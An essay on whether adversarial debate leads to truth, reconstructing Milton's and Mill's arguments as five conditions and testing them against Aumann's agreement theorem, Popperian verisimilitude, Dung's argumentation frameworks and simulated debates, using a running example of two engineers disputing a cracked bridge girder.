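# Whether adversarial debate leads to the truth, and when it fails

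## The claim and the five conditions it needs

Adversarial debate is an exchange in which parties defend incompatible positions and attack each other's arguments. Courts, parliaments, doctoral examinations and the letters pages of scientific journals all rely on it. People who defend these institutions often claim that debate is fair and also that, when opponents argue, object and revise, it tends to end nearer the truth than it began. The claim about truth is old, and its two best-known English statements come from arguments against censorship.

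### Milton and Mill

In 1644 the poet John Milton appealed to Parliament to reconsider a 1643 law licensing the press, as Solomon recounts in *History Speaks*. In *Areopagitica*, Milton imagined Truth and Falsehood grappling and asked "who ever knew Truth put to the worse in a free and open encounter?" He thought Truth was second in strength only to God and needed no licensing to win. He also argued, more mildly, that even people in error help to "polish and brighten the armoury of Truth".

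Milton is confident that truth will win, but he does not explain how falsehood loses. His claim also cannot be tested until someone specifies what a "free and open" encounter requires, because whenever truth loses, a defender can reply that the encounter was not free or open enough.

John Stuart Mill gave a fuller argument in *On Liberty* (1859), ending its second chapter with four grounds for free discussion. First, a silenced opinion may be true, and whoever silences it assumes he is infallible. Second, a false opinion may contain part of the truth that the prevailing opinion leaves out. The other two grounds apply even if the prevailing opinion is the whole truth. Mill argues that without opponents, most people will hold it as a prejudice, with little idea of the reasons for it, and that in time they will lose its meaning.

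Only two of Mill's four arguments are about reaching the truth: that a suppressed opinion may be true, and that it may be partly true. In the other two cases, people already have the truth, and debate improves the way they hold it. That may be worth a lot, but someone who can only recite the right answer is just as right as someone who can defend it. Mill does connect understanding to truth when he mentions that beliefs without grounds tend to collapse at the first bad argument against them, but he then sets the point aside. So evidence that debate deepens understanding doesn't by itself show that it leads to truth.

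The two truth-seeking arguments also imply different outcomes for a debate. If the silenced opinion is true, a good debate ends with one side replacing the other. If each side holds part of the truth, which Mill thought was more common, outright victory for either is a mistake. His example is Rousseau, whose attack on civilisation contained more error than the opinions it attacked, but also some truths they lacked. Mill thought few people have minds broad and impartial enough to combine such opposing views directly, so the views have to be combined through a rough struggle between partisans.

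Mill had much less faith than Milton in truth's own strength. *On Liberty* lists the heresies that persecutors successfully put down before Luther, and calls it sentimental to think that truth has any inherent power against the dungeon. Mill thought truth's real advantage was that later generations can rediscover it. He also distrusted ordinary judgment, reckoning that ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge a matter that is not self-evident. But he believed that people can correct their errors through experience and discussion together. He thought experience alone was not enough, because few facts are clear without interpretation, and no fact has any effect until someone brings it to people's attention.

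### What counts as adversarial debate

*Argument and Argumentation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a widespread view that argumentation is a public exchange of reasons, meant for an audience. That definition covers negotiation, one-sided persuasion and cooperative inquiry as well as debate. In a negotiation, the parties want something they cannot both have in full, such as money, and they can settle by splitting it, but a dispute over a fact, such as the cause of a fire, cannot be resolved that way. In one-sided persuasion, such as a sales pitch, nobody answers the speaker, so listeners have to catch any errors themselves. In cooperative inquiry, the parties look for an answer together and neither has a position to protect.

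A debater argues for a position but need not believe it. Barristers are debaters in this sense, and so was the devil's advocate, whom the Catholic Church appointed to argue against a candidate for sainthood. Mill admired the role, though he also insisted that students should hear opposing arguments from people who believe them.

Some philosophers think that all argument is adversarial. Trudy Govier held that anyone who believes a claim must think that those who deny it are wrong, and so opposes them in a minimal sense, without hostility. Phyllis Rooney replied that arguers who want the truth are partners, and that holding contradictory claims does not make them opponents. Casey (2020), in *Adversariality and Argumentation*, reviews this exchange and defends a version of Govier's view on new grounds. He distinguishes adversariality of interest, where two people want the same thing, such as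 a parking space, from adversarial interaction, where each tries to impose a result on the other or to stop the other from doing so. Argument is adversarial only in the second sense, he argues. One person's true belief takes nothing away from anyone else's, but belief is involuntary. Nobody can decide to believe that 5 + 4 = 11, even for the reward of an ice cream. Someone who presents good evidence therefore changes another person's belief without that person choosing it, and the change may bring embarrassment, strained friendships and further beliefs to revise. Argument is adversarial in this sense even between people who agree.

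That seems a fair point about belief, but it makes "adversarial" too broad to be useful here. If every argument is adversarial, we can't ask whether adversarial arguments reach the truth more often than other kinds. We can ask this under the narrower definition, which requires incompatible positions and mutual attack. Casey's second distinction, between beliefs and commitments, is more useful. A commitment is a public stand that a speaker can take up or drop at will, while a belief is private and can't be taken up or dropped that way.

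Dutilh Novaes, a philosopher of argument, thinks that whether people should argue adversarially depends on whether their interests already conflict or converge. For two people who want only the truth, Lumer (2024), in *Rules for Epistemically Oriented Argumentative Dialogues*, recommends a game called Disputation, which he first published in 1988. It has thirty types of move and nine rules about which move must follow which. One player is nominally the proponent and the other the opponent, but both have a duty of truthfulness and a duty to comment. Players must announce any weakness they notice in their own arguments, and must agree when they find the other's thesis true and well justified. They may not raise an objection they know has a good answer merely to tire the other side out. The game ends when both accept a thesis and the justification for it.

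Lumer contrasts this with the "persuasion dialogue" of the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, where the aim is to win. The proponent wins by deriving his thesis from what the opponent has conceded, and the opponent wins by making the proponent retract it. Lumer objects that such a win may change nobody's mind. Once the opponent has granted the premises and the inference, the conclusion counts as conceded, whatever he privately thinks of it.

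The two games differ most in how inconvenient facts come out. Disputation requires players to reveal them, and Lumer grants that this presupposes trust in the other player to do the same. Adversarial debaters have no such agreement, so a fact that damages one side usually comes out because the other side found it and had something to gain by revealing it.

Debates also differ in who settles them. Two colleagues at a whiteboard settle their own debate when one gives way. In a trial, a judge or jury decides between the positions and argues for none of them. Researchers who have AI systems debate each other also use a judge, who is human. With a judge, it does not matter if neither debater is persuaded, and Mill more or less expected that neither would be. He admitted that free discussion often makes sectarians worse, but thought it had a good effect on "the calmer and more disinterested bystander".

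### The argument in five premises

Neither Milton nor Mill set the claim out premise by premise. Rebuilt as an argument, it runs:

1. Search: the debaters can between them find the considerations that decide the question.
2. Disclosure: for each such consideration, someone has a motive to state it.
3. Refutability: a false position has a flaw that a debater can show within the limits of the debate, and a true position has none that survives reply.
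4. Recognition: whoever decides can tell a sound objection from an unsound one when shown both.
5. Revision: people give up refuted positions, and do not go back to them.

Therefore the outcome of the debate tends toward the truth.

Together, search and disclosure give the decider the considerations that settle the question. If refutability holds, those considerations refute the false positions but not the true one. Recognition means that the decider sees this, and revision means that the result lasts.

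Refutability and recognition are easy to confuse. Refutability, on which the philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science, depends on the question and the debaters' time and tools, while recognition depends on the listener. For example, a debater may give a correct proof that the audience cannot follow.

Because a debater's beliefs can differ from their public commitments, revision can fail in two ways. The debater may concede a position but still believe it, or keep defending one they no longer believe.

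The argument so far has a gap, because a flawless debate between false positions would refute them all without supplying a true one. Search therefore has to cover answers as well as evidence. Somebody must think of the true answer or, in the case Mill thought more common, the right combination of two partly true ones.

The word "tends" also needs a comparison. A process is truth-conducive if it makes a true outcome more likely than it was beforehand, or than it would be under a stated alternative, such as asking one expert or tossing a coin. A debate could pass one of these tests and fail another.

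### Two engineers and a cracked bridge

Inspectors find a long crack in a steel girder of a county road bridge. The county's engineer says a single overloaded lorry cracked it on a freezing night. The haulage company that owns the lorry hires its own engineer, who blames fatigue, saying that years of ordinary traffic flexed the girder until a crack started at a weld and gradually grew. Suppose fatigue is the right answer.

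If all five conditions hold, the haulier's engineer asks for the broken piece and puts it under a microscope. She finds curved lines, which a fatigue crack can leave as it stops and starts but a single sudden break does not. She reports them at once, since they clear her client. The county's engineer objects that the work crew scratched the surface with their saw when they cut the piece out. She points out that the lines have rust in them and that the saw cut is only two days old. He knows enough about steel to see that this settles it, so he drops the lorry theory, and the county checks the same weld on its other bridges.

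Without search, the same dispute can go wrong. Both engineers know a lot about loads, but neither has ever worked on fractures, so nobody thinks to look at the broken surface, and the crew sells the girder for scrap. The engineers argue honestly for a week about how much the lorry weighed, and the better-prepared one wins.

Disclosure can fail even when the debaters disagree sharply. Imagine one firm designed the weld, used it on forty bridges and now employs both engineers. One blames the lorry and the other blames a bad batch of steel. Both have seen the curved lines, and neither gains anything by mentioning them. The steel turns out to be fine, so the lorry gets the blame.

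The two broken faces might instead have rubbed together for months before anyone noticed the crack, wearing the lines away. Both explanations would then fit the remaining evidence. The lorry theory would still be false, but nobody could show it, so refutability would fail. It would also fail if the only proof were in ten years of traffic records and the hearing lasted one afternoon.

Recognition fails when the judge can't tell which side is right, as when a county councillor with no training in metals runs that hearing. One engineer shows him a photograph and says the lines mean fatigue. The other says they are saw marks. A metallurgist could tell from the rust who is right, but the councillor can't, so he sides with the county's engineer, whom he has known for years.

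In the last case, the county's engineer loses the argument and admits it. Six months later, he signs a new inspection manual that warns about overloaded lorries but doesn't mention welds, so the county fails to retain the right answer the debate had reached. He may never really have stopped blaming the lorry, or he may have changed his mind but found the old explanation easier to defend to his employer.

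The conclusion depends on all five premises, so fairly high confidence in each gives much lower confidence that all of them are true. To use invented numbers, if each condition holds in 90% of debates, independently of the others, all five hold together in 0.9^5, or about 59%, of debates. If there are two positions, one of them true, and any failure leaves the result to chance, the true position wins about 80% of the time (0.59 plus half of 0.41). If every failure instead makes the false position win, the true position wins 59% of the time. If each condition holds in only 80% of debates, the two figures fall to 66% and 33%, and the second is worse than a coin toss. So it matters which position a failure favours, as well as how often failures happen. The worn-away fracture surface favours neither engineer, but if both engineers keep quiet about the weld, the county will get a wrong answer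 whichever of them wins.

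## How agreement, victory and belief differ from truth

A debate can seem to succeed when the parties agree, one side wins, or somebody changes their mind. Milton and Mill claimed that debate makes people's beliefs truer, which none of these outcomes guarantees.

People can agree on a mistake. In *A Pragma-Dialectical Default on the Question of Truth*, Botting (2010) discusses a group of gamblers who all accept the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a fair coin is more likely to land tails after a run of heads. They discuss the next toss in good faith, apply the rule they share, and wrongly agree that tails is more likely.

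One side can also win against a well-supported claim. Botting discusses Lumer's case of an arguer who has justified beliefs and valid inferences, but whose opponent accepts none of the premises he needs. If the rules let him argue only from shared premises, he has to withdraw his claim. Botting points out that withdrawing it doesn't mean accepting its opposite, so he needn't end up believing anything false. But a spectator who judges the claim only by who backed down will wrongly conclude that it was poorly supported.

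A debate can change people's minds a great deal and still move them away from the truth. Suppose the councillor in the bridge case starts out 60% confident that fatigue cracked the girder, which it did, and the county engineer's confident talk about saw marks brings him down to 30%. Debaters can also mislead themselves, as when they come to believe whichever side they were assigned.

A debate can also move people closer to the truth without producing agreement or a winner. Suppose fatigue caused a failure, and two engineers who initially gave that explanation probabilities of 10% and 50% finish at 40% and 80%. Both are nearer the truth, although they are still 40 percentage points apart and neither has conceded.

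### What rational agreement guarantees

Agreement might seem better evidence of truth when the people agreeing are honest and perfectly rational. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves a theorem about two such people. A person's prior is their credence (degree of belief, expressed as a probability) before receiving any private information, and their posterior is their credence afterwards. If the two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then their posteriors are equal. "Common knowledge" means that each knows both posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Two people who trust each other can make their posteriors common knowledge by telling each other what they are.

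To prove this, call the two people Ann and Ben, and let P be the set of possibilities that their common knowledge leaves open. P divides into pieces, one for each thing Ann might have observed. Ann's posterior q is common knowledge, so it is the same in every piece. The event therefore takes up a fraction q of each piece, and so of P as a whole. The same reasoning shows that Ben's posterior is also the event's share of P, so the two posteriors are equal.

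This proof doesn't depend on whether the event happens. It also doesn't require P to be small, so Ann and Ben may agree while leaving open many possibilities that they could have ruled out by sharing their information.

Common knowledge is a demanding condition. Aumann gives a small example, restated here with cards, in which two people know each other's posteriors and still differ. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and the question is whether it is a 1 or a 4. Ann learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Ben learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1, so Ann's posterior is 1/2, while Ben, who can rule out only the 4, has a posterior of 1/3. Each can work out the other's posterior. But the posteriors are not common knowledge, because for all Ben knows the card is the 3, in which case Ann would not know whether he had seen the 4.

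Ann and Ben come to agree by telling each other their estimates. Ben learns nothing from Ann's 1/2, because she would have said it whatever she saw. Ann learns from Ben's 1/3 that the card isn't the 4. If it were the 3, she would now know that and drop to 0. Instead she says 1/2 again, so Ben rules out the 3 and moves to 1/2 as well.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such exchanges always end in agreement if the two people share a prior and each has finitely many possible pieces of information. But they also showed that, for any number n, the two people can repeat the same conflicting credences for n − 1 steps before agreeing.

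Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved in *Rational Dialogues* that any finite sequence of stated credences could be the start of a perfectly rational exchange, unless one person claims certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree. For example, two people could each say 1/4 twice and then settle on 3/4. So a reader can't tell from the stated opinions alone whether the speakers have finished learning from each other.

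Real debaters are far from meeting these assumptions. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree heartily, which might mean that their priors differ or that they make systematic errors. The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested to him that people may disregard unpleasant information. Barristers and other debaters who are assigned a side also fail the honesty condition.

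### Two coins

Even ideal reasoners can agree before they have pooled what they know. Suppose Ann and Ben each toss a fair coin in private, and the question is whether the coins match. Ann sees heads. Ben's coin is as likely to be heads as tails, so she says the probability of a match is 1/2. She would have said the same if she had seen tails, so Ben learns nothing about her coin, and he says 1/2 for the same reason. They now agree, their credences are common knowledge, and exchanging credences again will not change them, even though their two observations together would settle the question. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) give an equivalent example in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* and call the result a false consensus.

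If Ann says "heads" instead of stating her credence of 1/2, Ben can compare her coin with his and know whether they match. Sharing evidence can settle questions that sharing opinions can't, because a credence reduces everything behind it to one number.

Another of Aumann's examples shows that people can state the same probability after seeing different evidence. Two people start out thinking that every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. After seeing some tosses, each should expect heads next time with probability (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). Someone who has seen a single head says 2/3, and so does someone who has seen three heads and a tail. Suppose Ann says 2/3 and Ben says 1/3. If she saw three heads and a tail and he saw three tails and a head, their combined evidence supports 1/2. If she saw only a single head and his tosses were the same, it supports 3/7. Ann and Ben state the same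 probabilities in both cases, but they can find the right answer by listing their tosses.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call such failures rare. They proved that, with probability 1, people who exchange credences reach in one step the answer they would get by pooling their information directly. The fair coins are a special case because Ann has the same credence whether she sees heads or tails. If each coin lands heads 51% of the time, she says 51% after heads and 49% after tails, so anyone who hears her credence can tell how her coin landed. A forum review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* makes the same point with slightly uneven dice.

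That is reassuring for ideal reasoners but much less so for people, who rarely state their confidence to the nearest percentage point. If Ann and Ben round to the nearest ten, they again say 50%. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two ideal reasoners can get within a margin ε of each other by exchanging about 1/ε² bits, however much they know. Approximate agreement therefore takes little communication, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasoners have used what they know.

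Kong and Schoenebeck proved that agreement does pool people's information when their pieces of information are independent once the outcome is fixed, as with two witnesses who make unrelated mistakes. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, proved a similar result when each piece of information is less useful to someone who already has the other. In the coin example, by contrast, seeing one coin is useless without the other, but seeing both settles the answer.

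Arguments often need a premise from each side, as in the coin example. Suppose the haulage company's records show that its lorry crossed the bridge on Tuesday, and the county's maintenance log mentions a crack on Monday. Neither date means much alone, but together they show that the lorry didn't cause the crack. Two engineers who only compared how confident they were that the lorry was to blame might never find this out.

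### Compromise and consensus

Some theorists value an agreed outcome because it is fair. Chung and Duggan (2019), in *A Formal Theory of Democratic Deliberation*, model a discussion as a set of positions and a set of arguments, each of which ranks all the positions. In their example, a couple is choosing a car:

| Argument | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy | luxury sedan | minivan | sports car |
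| Cost | minivan | sports car | luxury sedan |
| Performance | sports car | luxury sedan | minivan |

There is an argument against each of the three cars, so a couple who can reuse any argument at any time may go round in circles forever. Chung and Duggan prevent this with a rule that once someone has used an argument to support a car, the couple can reuse it only for a car that does better by that argument than the first car did. The discussion then has to end, but it can end with any of the three cars, depending on the order of the arguments.

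Chung and Duggan then turn the discussion into a debate by giving the couple opposite preferences. The wife likes the sports car best and the minivan least, and her husband the reverse. The spouses take turns, and each plans ahead to get the best final result. Chung and Duggan prove that the debate now always ends with the sedan, whichever car the couple starts from. In the sequence of arguments they describe, each spouse argues for the car they like least. The wife praises the minivan's price. If she used up the performance argument on the sports car instead, her husband could replace it with the sedan on fuel economy and later bring in the minivan on cost. For the same reason, he praises the sports car's performance. That leaves only fuel economy, which favours the sedan.

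The result is similar for any odd number of arguments. If each argument's top-ranked position is placed in order of one debater's preferences, the debate ends at the middle one, which Chung and Duggan call the compromise position.

They claim that this outcome is fair and legitimate, but their model has no term for truth. Suppose, for example, that the positions are estimates of a bridge's safe load, 10, 20 and 40 tonnes, with one argument for each. A debater who wants a high limit and one who wants a low limit will settle on 20, even if the right answer is 40 and the argument for it rests on a careful load test while the other two rest on rules of thumb. Every argument gets one place in the line, however good it is, and no debater can remove an argument by refuting it. The middle position might be a good estimate if arguments tended to err equally in both directions, but nothing in the debate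 makes them do so.

Botting makes a more direct case that aiming at consensus serves truth. He defends pragma-dialectics, Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst's theory that the purpose of argument is to resolve disputes under ten rules. Critics such as Lumer object that agreement has no necessary connection with truth. Botting concedes that any single consensus may be false, like the gamblers', but he thinks consensus is reliable in the long run because people carry their commitments from one discussion to the next. The gamblers presumably accept the evidence of their own eyes, so when their predictions keep failing, their commitments become inconsistent and they have to give up the fallacy. He compares consensus to perception, which we trust by default although it is sometimes wrong.

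I think the coin deserves most of the credit here.

Gamblers who never looked at the results could keep their consensus forever. Looking isn't enough, because tails comes up half the time, and they have to keep count to notice that it doesn't come up more often. Some questions arise only once and are never tested, such as what cracked a girder that the crew has already sold for scrap. Botting's argument gives little reason to presume that a consensus on such questions is true.

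### What "nearer the truth" can mean

Many debates end with a position that is partly false, so it would help to be able to say that one false position is nearer the truth than another. Popper wanted to compare scientific theories in this way, and wrote that the idea matters most for theories we know are at best approximations (quoted in Critical Rationalism, *Popper on verisimilitude*, 2013).

Under Popper's definition of truthlikeness, or verisimilitude, theory A is nearer the truth than theory B if A entails every truth that B entails and no falsehood that B doesn't. A must also entail a truth that B doesn't, or avoid a falsehood that B entails.

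In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that one false theory can't add truths to another without also adding falsehoods. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster says only that it is cold, and another says that it is cold and rainy. The second forecast adds a truth, "it is rainy", but also a falsehood, "it is cold and rainy", which the first didn't entail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* gives the general argument that joining any extra truth to a falsehood the theory already entails produces an extra falsehood.

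On Popper's definition, theory A also can't get closer to the truth than theory B by dropping only some of B's falsehoods. Let f be a falsehood that A still entails and g one that only B entails. Then "if f, then g" is true, because f is false. B entails this conditional because it entails g. A doesn't, because A entails f and would then have to entail g as well. A therefore lacks a truth that B entails. Smith (1984) states the result in *What is Wrong with Verisimilitude*: one theory can be closer to the truth than another on Popper's definition only if it contains no false sentences.

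Philosophers have tried to repair the definition. Niiniluoto describes Gerhard Schurz's proposal to count only a theory's relevant consequences, which is meant to exclude artificial compounds like those in the proofs. Miller's weather example shows the problem with a simpler idea, which is to list the basic features of the situation and count how many each theory gets right.

Suppose again that it is hot, rainy and windy. Ann says it is cold, rainy and windy, which is one mistake. Ben says it is cold, dry and still, which is three. Call the weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. The true weather is then hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. In these terms, Ben's forecast is cold, Minnesotan and Arizonan, which is one mistake. Ann's is cold, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan, which is three, so the ranking has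 reversed even though neither forecast has changed.

Logic alone can't choose between the two lists. "Minnesotan" may seem contrived because it is built out of "hot" and "rainy", but someone who grew up with Miller's vocabulary could define "rainy" as "hot and Minnesotan, or cold and not Minnesotan", and find that just as contrived. We need some other reason to care about rain, such as having to decide whether to take an umbrella. The same problem affects any score that counts true claims, including the scores used in computer simulations of debate, so whoever keeps the score has to choose the list beforehand and defend it.

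### Usable measures

The problem disappears for a single yes-or-no question, such as whether fatigue cracked the girder. A person's credence in the true answer then measures how near they are to the truth. A common score is squared error, the square of the difference between the person's credence in a claim and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

The simplest way to test a debate is to compare the judge's accuracy before and after it. If the councillor raises his probability for fatigue from 40% to 70%, and fatigue is the right answer, his squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.09. One such improvement could be luck, because a judge who always moves towards the smoother speaker will improve whenever that speaker happens to be right. The test therefore needs many debates on questions with known answers.

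Comparing the debate's accuracy with that of an alternative procedure is a harder test. Suppose the councillor would have reached 90% by reading one metallurgist's report, for a squared error of 0.01. The debate made his belief more accurate, but the report would have done better, perhaps for less money.

For ideal reasoners, it is also possible to say where the remaining error comes from. Let Y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, let a be a debater's final credence, and let m be the credence that all the debaters' information would support if they pooled it. Frongillo and colleagues use the fact that average squared errors then add up:

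E[(Y − a)²] = E[(Y − m)²] + E[(m − a)²]

The first term on the right is the error that would remain even if the debaters shared all their evidence, because they never found the evidence they needed. The second is the error that remains because the exchange didn't bring out evidence they had. For the two coins, the total is 1/4, all of it in the second term. Frongillo and colleagues sometimes call m "the truth" because the debaters can't hope to do better, but m can be badly wrong if their evidence is misleading.

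Calibration measures whether stated confidence matches results. About 70% of the claims that a calibrated person calls 70% likely turn out to be true. If gamblers say that tails is 70% likely after a run of heads, no single toss can expose the fallacy, but their record over a hundred such tosses will, because only about fifty will land tails.

But a person can be calibrated and still know very little. Ann and Ben are perfectly calibrated when they give every pair of coins a 1/2 chance of matching, because half of all pairs match. If they showed each other their coins, they would be right every time.

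## Argument as problem solving without a central controller

Ann and Ben could settle their question by showing each other their coins, because the coins had already landed. In most disputes, nobody knows at first which facts matter, and the debaters still have to find them. A manager could divide up that work only if they already had a fair idea of where to look for the answer. Without a manager, people can work in small steps, where one proposes an answer, another objects, and the first revises it, though none of them sees the whole problem.

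### Proponents and sceptics at work together

Kornfeld and Hewitt (1981), in *The Scientific Community Metaphor*, wanted computer programs to solve problems the way scientists do. They argued that the success of science depends critically on concurrency and pluralism. Concurrency means that many people work at once and can use each other's results as they appear. Pluralism means that incompatible theories can coexist, and work can continue before anyone chooses between them. They developed a version of a programming language, Ether, in which separate processes could propose, support and oppose ideas.

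The sceptics in this scheme save effort. *ETHER* (Kornfeld, 1979), an earlier account of the language, describes programs that split a goal into subgoals and pursue them all in parallel. Other processes, called opponents, try at the same time to show that a subgoal is unattainable. If an opponent succeeds, work on that subgoal stops.

The puzzle SEND + MORE = MONEY, in which each letter stands for a different digit, shows how this helps. M must be 1, because two four-digit numbers can't add up to 20,000, and S must then be 8 or 9 for the sum to reach five digits. Suppose one person assumes that S is 8 and starts trying values for the other letters, while a sceptic tries to show that S can't be 8. If S is 8, the thousands column needs a 1 carried from the hundreds, which makes O equal to 0. The hundreds column can then carry a 1 only if E is 9 and N is 0, but O and N can't both be 0, so S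 must be 9. The sceptic has saved everyone else a lot of work without solving the puzzle or knowing what the others were trying.

Kornfeld (1981), in *The Use of Parallelism to Implement a Heuristic Search*, tested a program on addition puzzles of this kind. The program could work on many incompatible hypotheses at once and shift computing power between them as it ran. Kornfeld found that it was more efficient, on average, than a corresponding sequential program.

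Pluralism can bring such a gain even without extra computers, because it limits the time lost on a long false trail. Suppose one of two hypotheses is right and takes 10 steps to confirm, while the wrong one takes 100 steps to exhaust. Someone who picks one at random and finishes it before trying the other will need either 10 steps or 110, an average of 60. Someone who alternates between them will need about 20. If the wrong hypothesis takes only 10 steps to exhaust, alternating is slightly worse, at 20 steps against an average of 15.

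Adversarial debate provides some of this insurance, because each side has a reason to keep working on its own hypothesis. In the bridge dispute, one engineer looks into the lorry and the other looks into fatigue. But two debaters cover only two hypotheses. If a batch of bad steel had caused the crack, both engineers might have searched hard and found nothing useful. A scientific community has room for someone with a third hypothesis, while a trial or a formal debate usually doesn't.

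### Which arguments survive

In a number puzzle, a proof that S can't be 8 settles the question, but in most disputes people can object to the objection too. They then need a way to decide which arguments to accept, given all the objections. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed one in 1995.

Dung's argumentation framework has only two ingredients: a set of arguments, and a list of which arguments attack which. What the arguments are about doesn't matter. The most cautious of his rules for deciding which arguments to accept picks out a set called the grounded extension. The procedure is:

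1. Accept every argument that has no attackers.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers are all now rejected.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The accepted arguments are the grounded extension. Any that are neither accepted nor rejected at the end are undecided.

The same procedure can be written mathematically. A set of arguments S defends an argument if, for each of its attackers, some member of S attacks that attacker. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. Applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, gives F(∅), F(F(∅)) and so on. The set never shrinks, so with finitely many arguments it eventually stops growing, and the final set is called the grounded extension. This process needs no central controller, because the status of each argument can be decided from the status of its direct attackers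 alone.

The engineers' exchange makes a chain of three:

- A: The curved lines on the broken face show that fatigue cracked the girder.
- B: The work crew's saw made those lines.
- C: The lines have rust in them, and the saw cut is only two days old.

Suppose argument B attacks argument A, and argument C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so it is accepted. B is therefore rejected, and A is accepted because B was its only attacker.

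Suppose instead that Ann testifies that Ben is an unreliable witness, Ben testifies that Cat is, and Cat testifies that Ann is. Every argument in this cycle has an attacker, so the procedure never gets past step 1, and the grounded extension is empty. Guessing doesn't help either. If we believe Ann, we must disbelieve Ben, which removes the only reason to doubt Cat, who says Ann is unreliable. If only two witnesses accused each other, we could consistently believe one and disbelieve the other. One outside fact would break the three-way cycle. If phone records show that Ann was abroad on the day in question, we reject her testimony, accept Ben's and reject Cat's.

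The result depends on which arguments people have put forward. Suppose the county's engineer answers C with D, that the crew washed the girder with salt water, which can rust bare steel overnight. Now D is accepted, C is rejected, B is accepted and A is rejected, so the fatigue explanation loses its support. If the other engineer then shows that the crew washed a different girder, A and C are accepted again, and B and D are rejected. In a chain like this, the first argument is accepted whenever the total number of arguments is odd, so whoever makes the last objection wins. The procedure accepts an argument that nobody has tried to refute yet just as it accepts one that nobody could refute. It also treats every listed attack as valid, so a bad objection from the councillor counts as much as a proof.

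### What an argument rules out

Gregor Betz's *Debate Dynamics* (2013) uses a model that represents the premises and conclusion of each argument. Kopecky (2022) describes a version of it in *Arguments as Drivers of Issue Polarisation in Debates Among Artificial Agents*. A position marks each claim on a list as true or false. An argument rules out every position that accepts all its premises but rejects its conclusion. A debater who holds such a position moves to the still tenable position that changes the fewest claims, with ties broken at random. The new position may combine parts of several people's views.

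There are three claims about the bridge: there are curved lines on the broken face, the lines are older than the saw cut, and fatigue cracked the girder. Each can be accepted or denied, so there are eight possible positions. The argument that the first two claims imply the third rules out only the position that accepts the first two and denies the third. If the county engineer holds that position, he has to give it up, but changing his mind about any one of the claims is enough. He can accept fatigue, deny that there are any lines, or deny that they are older than the cut.

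All three claims are true, so he started with one mistake. Accepting fatigue leaves him with none, but either of the other moves leaves him with two. If he chooses at random, he will average 4/3 mistakes, so he can expect a valid argument from true premises to leave him further from the truth.

The result is better if we average over the possible truths. If each of the seven remaining positions is equally likely to be true, the engineer's old position has 12/7 mistakes on average, and each of the three nearby positions has 11/7. The small gain comes from leaving a position that can't be true.

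As long as every argument is valid, none of them can rule out the true position. So as arguments accumulate, the tenable positions get fewer and the true one is always among them. Betz measures how far this has gone by a debate's density:

density = (n − log₂ T)/n

Here n is the number of claims and T is the number of positions still tenable. Density is 0 before anyone has argued and 1 when only one position is left. With 20 claims there are 1,048,576 positions at first, and 16 remain at a density of 0.8.

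In Betz's simulations, controversy on average moved the artificial debaters closer to the truth and to each other as density rose. Part of this follows from the set-up, because if a debate with valid arguments goes on until one position is left, everybody must hold it and it must be true. The simulations are more informative about earlier stages, when many false positions are still tenable and agreement is much weaker evidence of truth.

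The guarantee also depends on where the arguments come from. In Kopecky's version, no position counts as the true one, and a new argument only has to be consistent with the earlier ones. Such a debate could also end with everyone agreeing on the one remaining position, but the agreement would reflect only which arguments people happened to introduce.

Observation can steer real debaters towards the right revision where logic alone leaves the choice open. The model in the bridge example leaves this out. It treats all claims as equally easy to give up, but an engineer looking through a microscope can't easily deny that there are lines on the steel.

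### Whose premises to use

Kopecky used this model to study polarisation. Fifty people who each hold a different view disagree a lot, but they are polarised only if they form groups with a gap between them. His measure, group divergence, runs from 0 to 1 and compares each agent's average distance from members of its own group with its average distance from everyone else.

In the main experiment, 50 agents debated 20 claims, starting from random positions. At each step, one agent addressed an argument to another, and then all the agents checked whether they had to change position. All the agents in a debate used the same strategy for choosing arguments. Kopecky ran 1,000 debates for each of four strategies taken from Betz, and another 1,000 in which agents picked among the four at random.

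| Strategy | Premises | Conclusion | Average group divergence at density 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortify | speaker accepts them | speaker accepts it | 0.39 |
| Attack | speaker accepts them | speaker accepts it, listener rejects it | 0.41 |
| Convert | listener accepts them | speaker accepts it | 0.29 |
| Undercut | listener accepts them | speaker accepts it, listener rejects it | 0.31 |

Polarisation generally rose as arguments accumulated, but it rose less when speakers argued from premises their listeners already accepted. About 43% of attack debates reached a divergence of at least 0.4, compared with about 19% of convert debates. Only 0.8% of attack debates stayed below 0.2, compared with 16% of convert debates. Arguing from the listener's premises did little to prevent the worst cases, though. The most polarised tenth of debates averaged between about 0.50 and 0.54 under every strategy.

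Kopecky also started some debates with two groups of 25 who disagreed about every claim. Debates that used only fortify or attack arguments never overcame this split, while convert and undercut arguments quickly brought the groups closer together. When two groups disagree about everything, each side rejects every premise the other accepts. An argument from the speaker's own premises therefore rules out nobody's position, so nobody has to change their position. An argument from the other side's premises to a conclusion they reject rules out the position of all 25 of them.

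This problem arises because debaters argue only from premises that their own side accepts, not because debate is adversarial. Undercutting is adversarial too, since the speaker shows that the opponent's own beliefs commit him to something he denies, much as the proponent does in Walton and Krabbe's persuasion dialogue.

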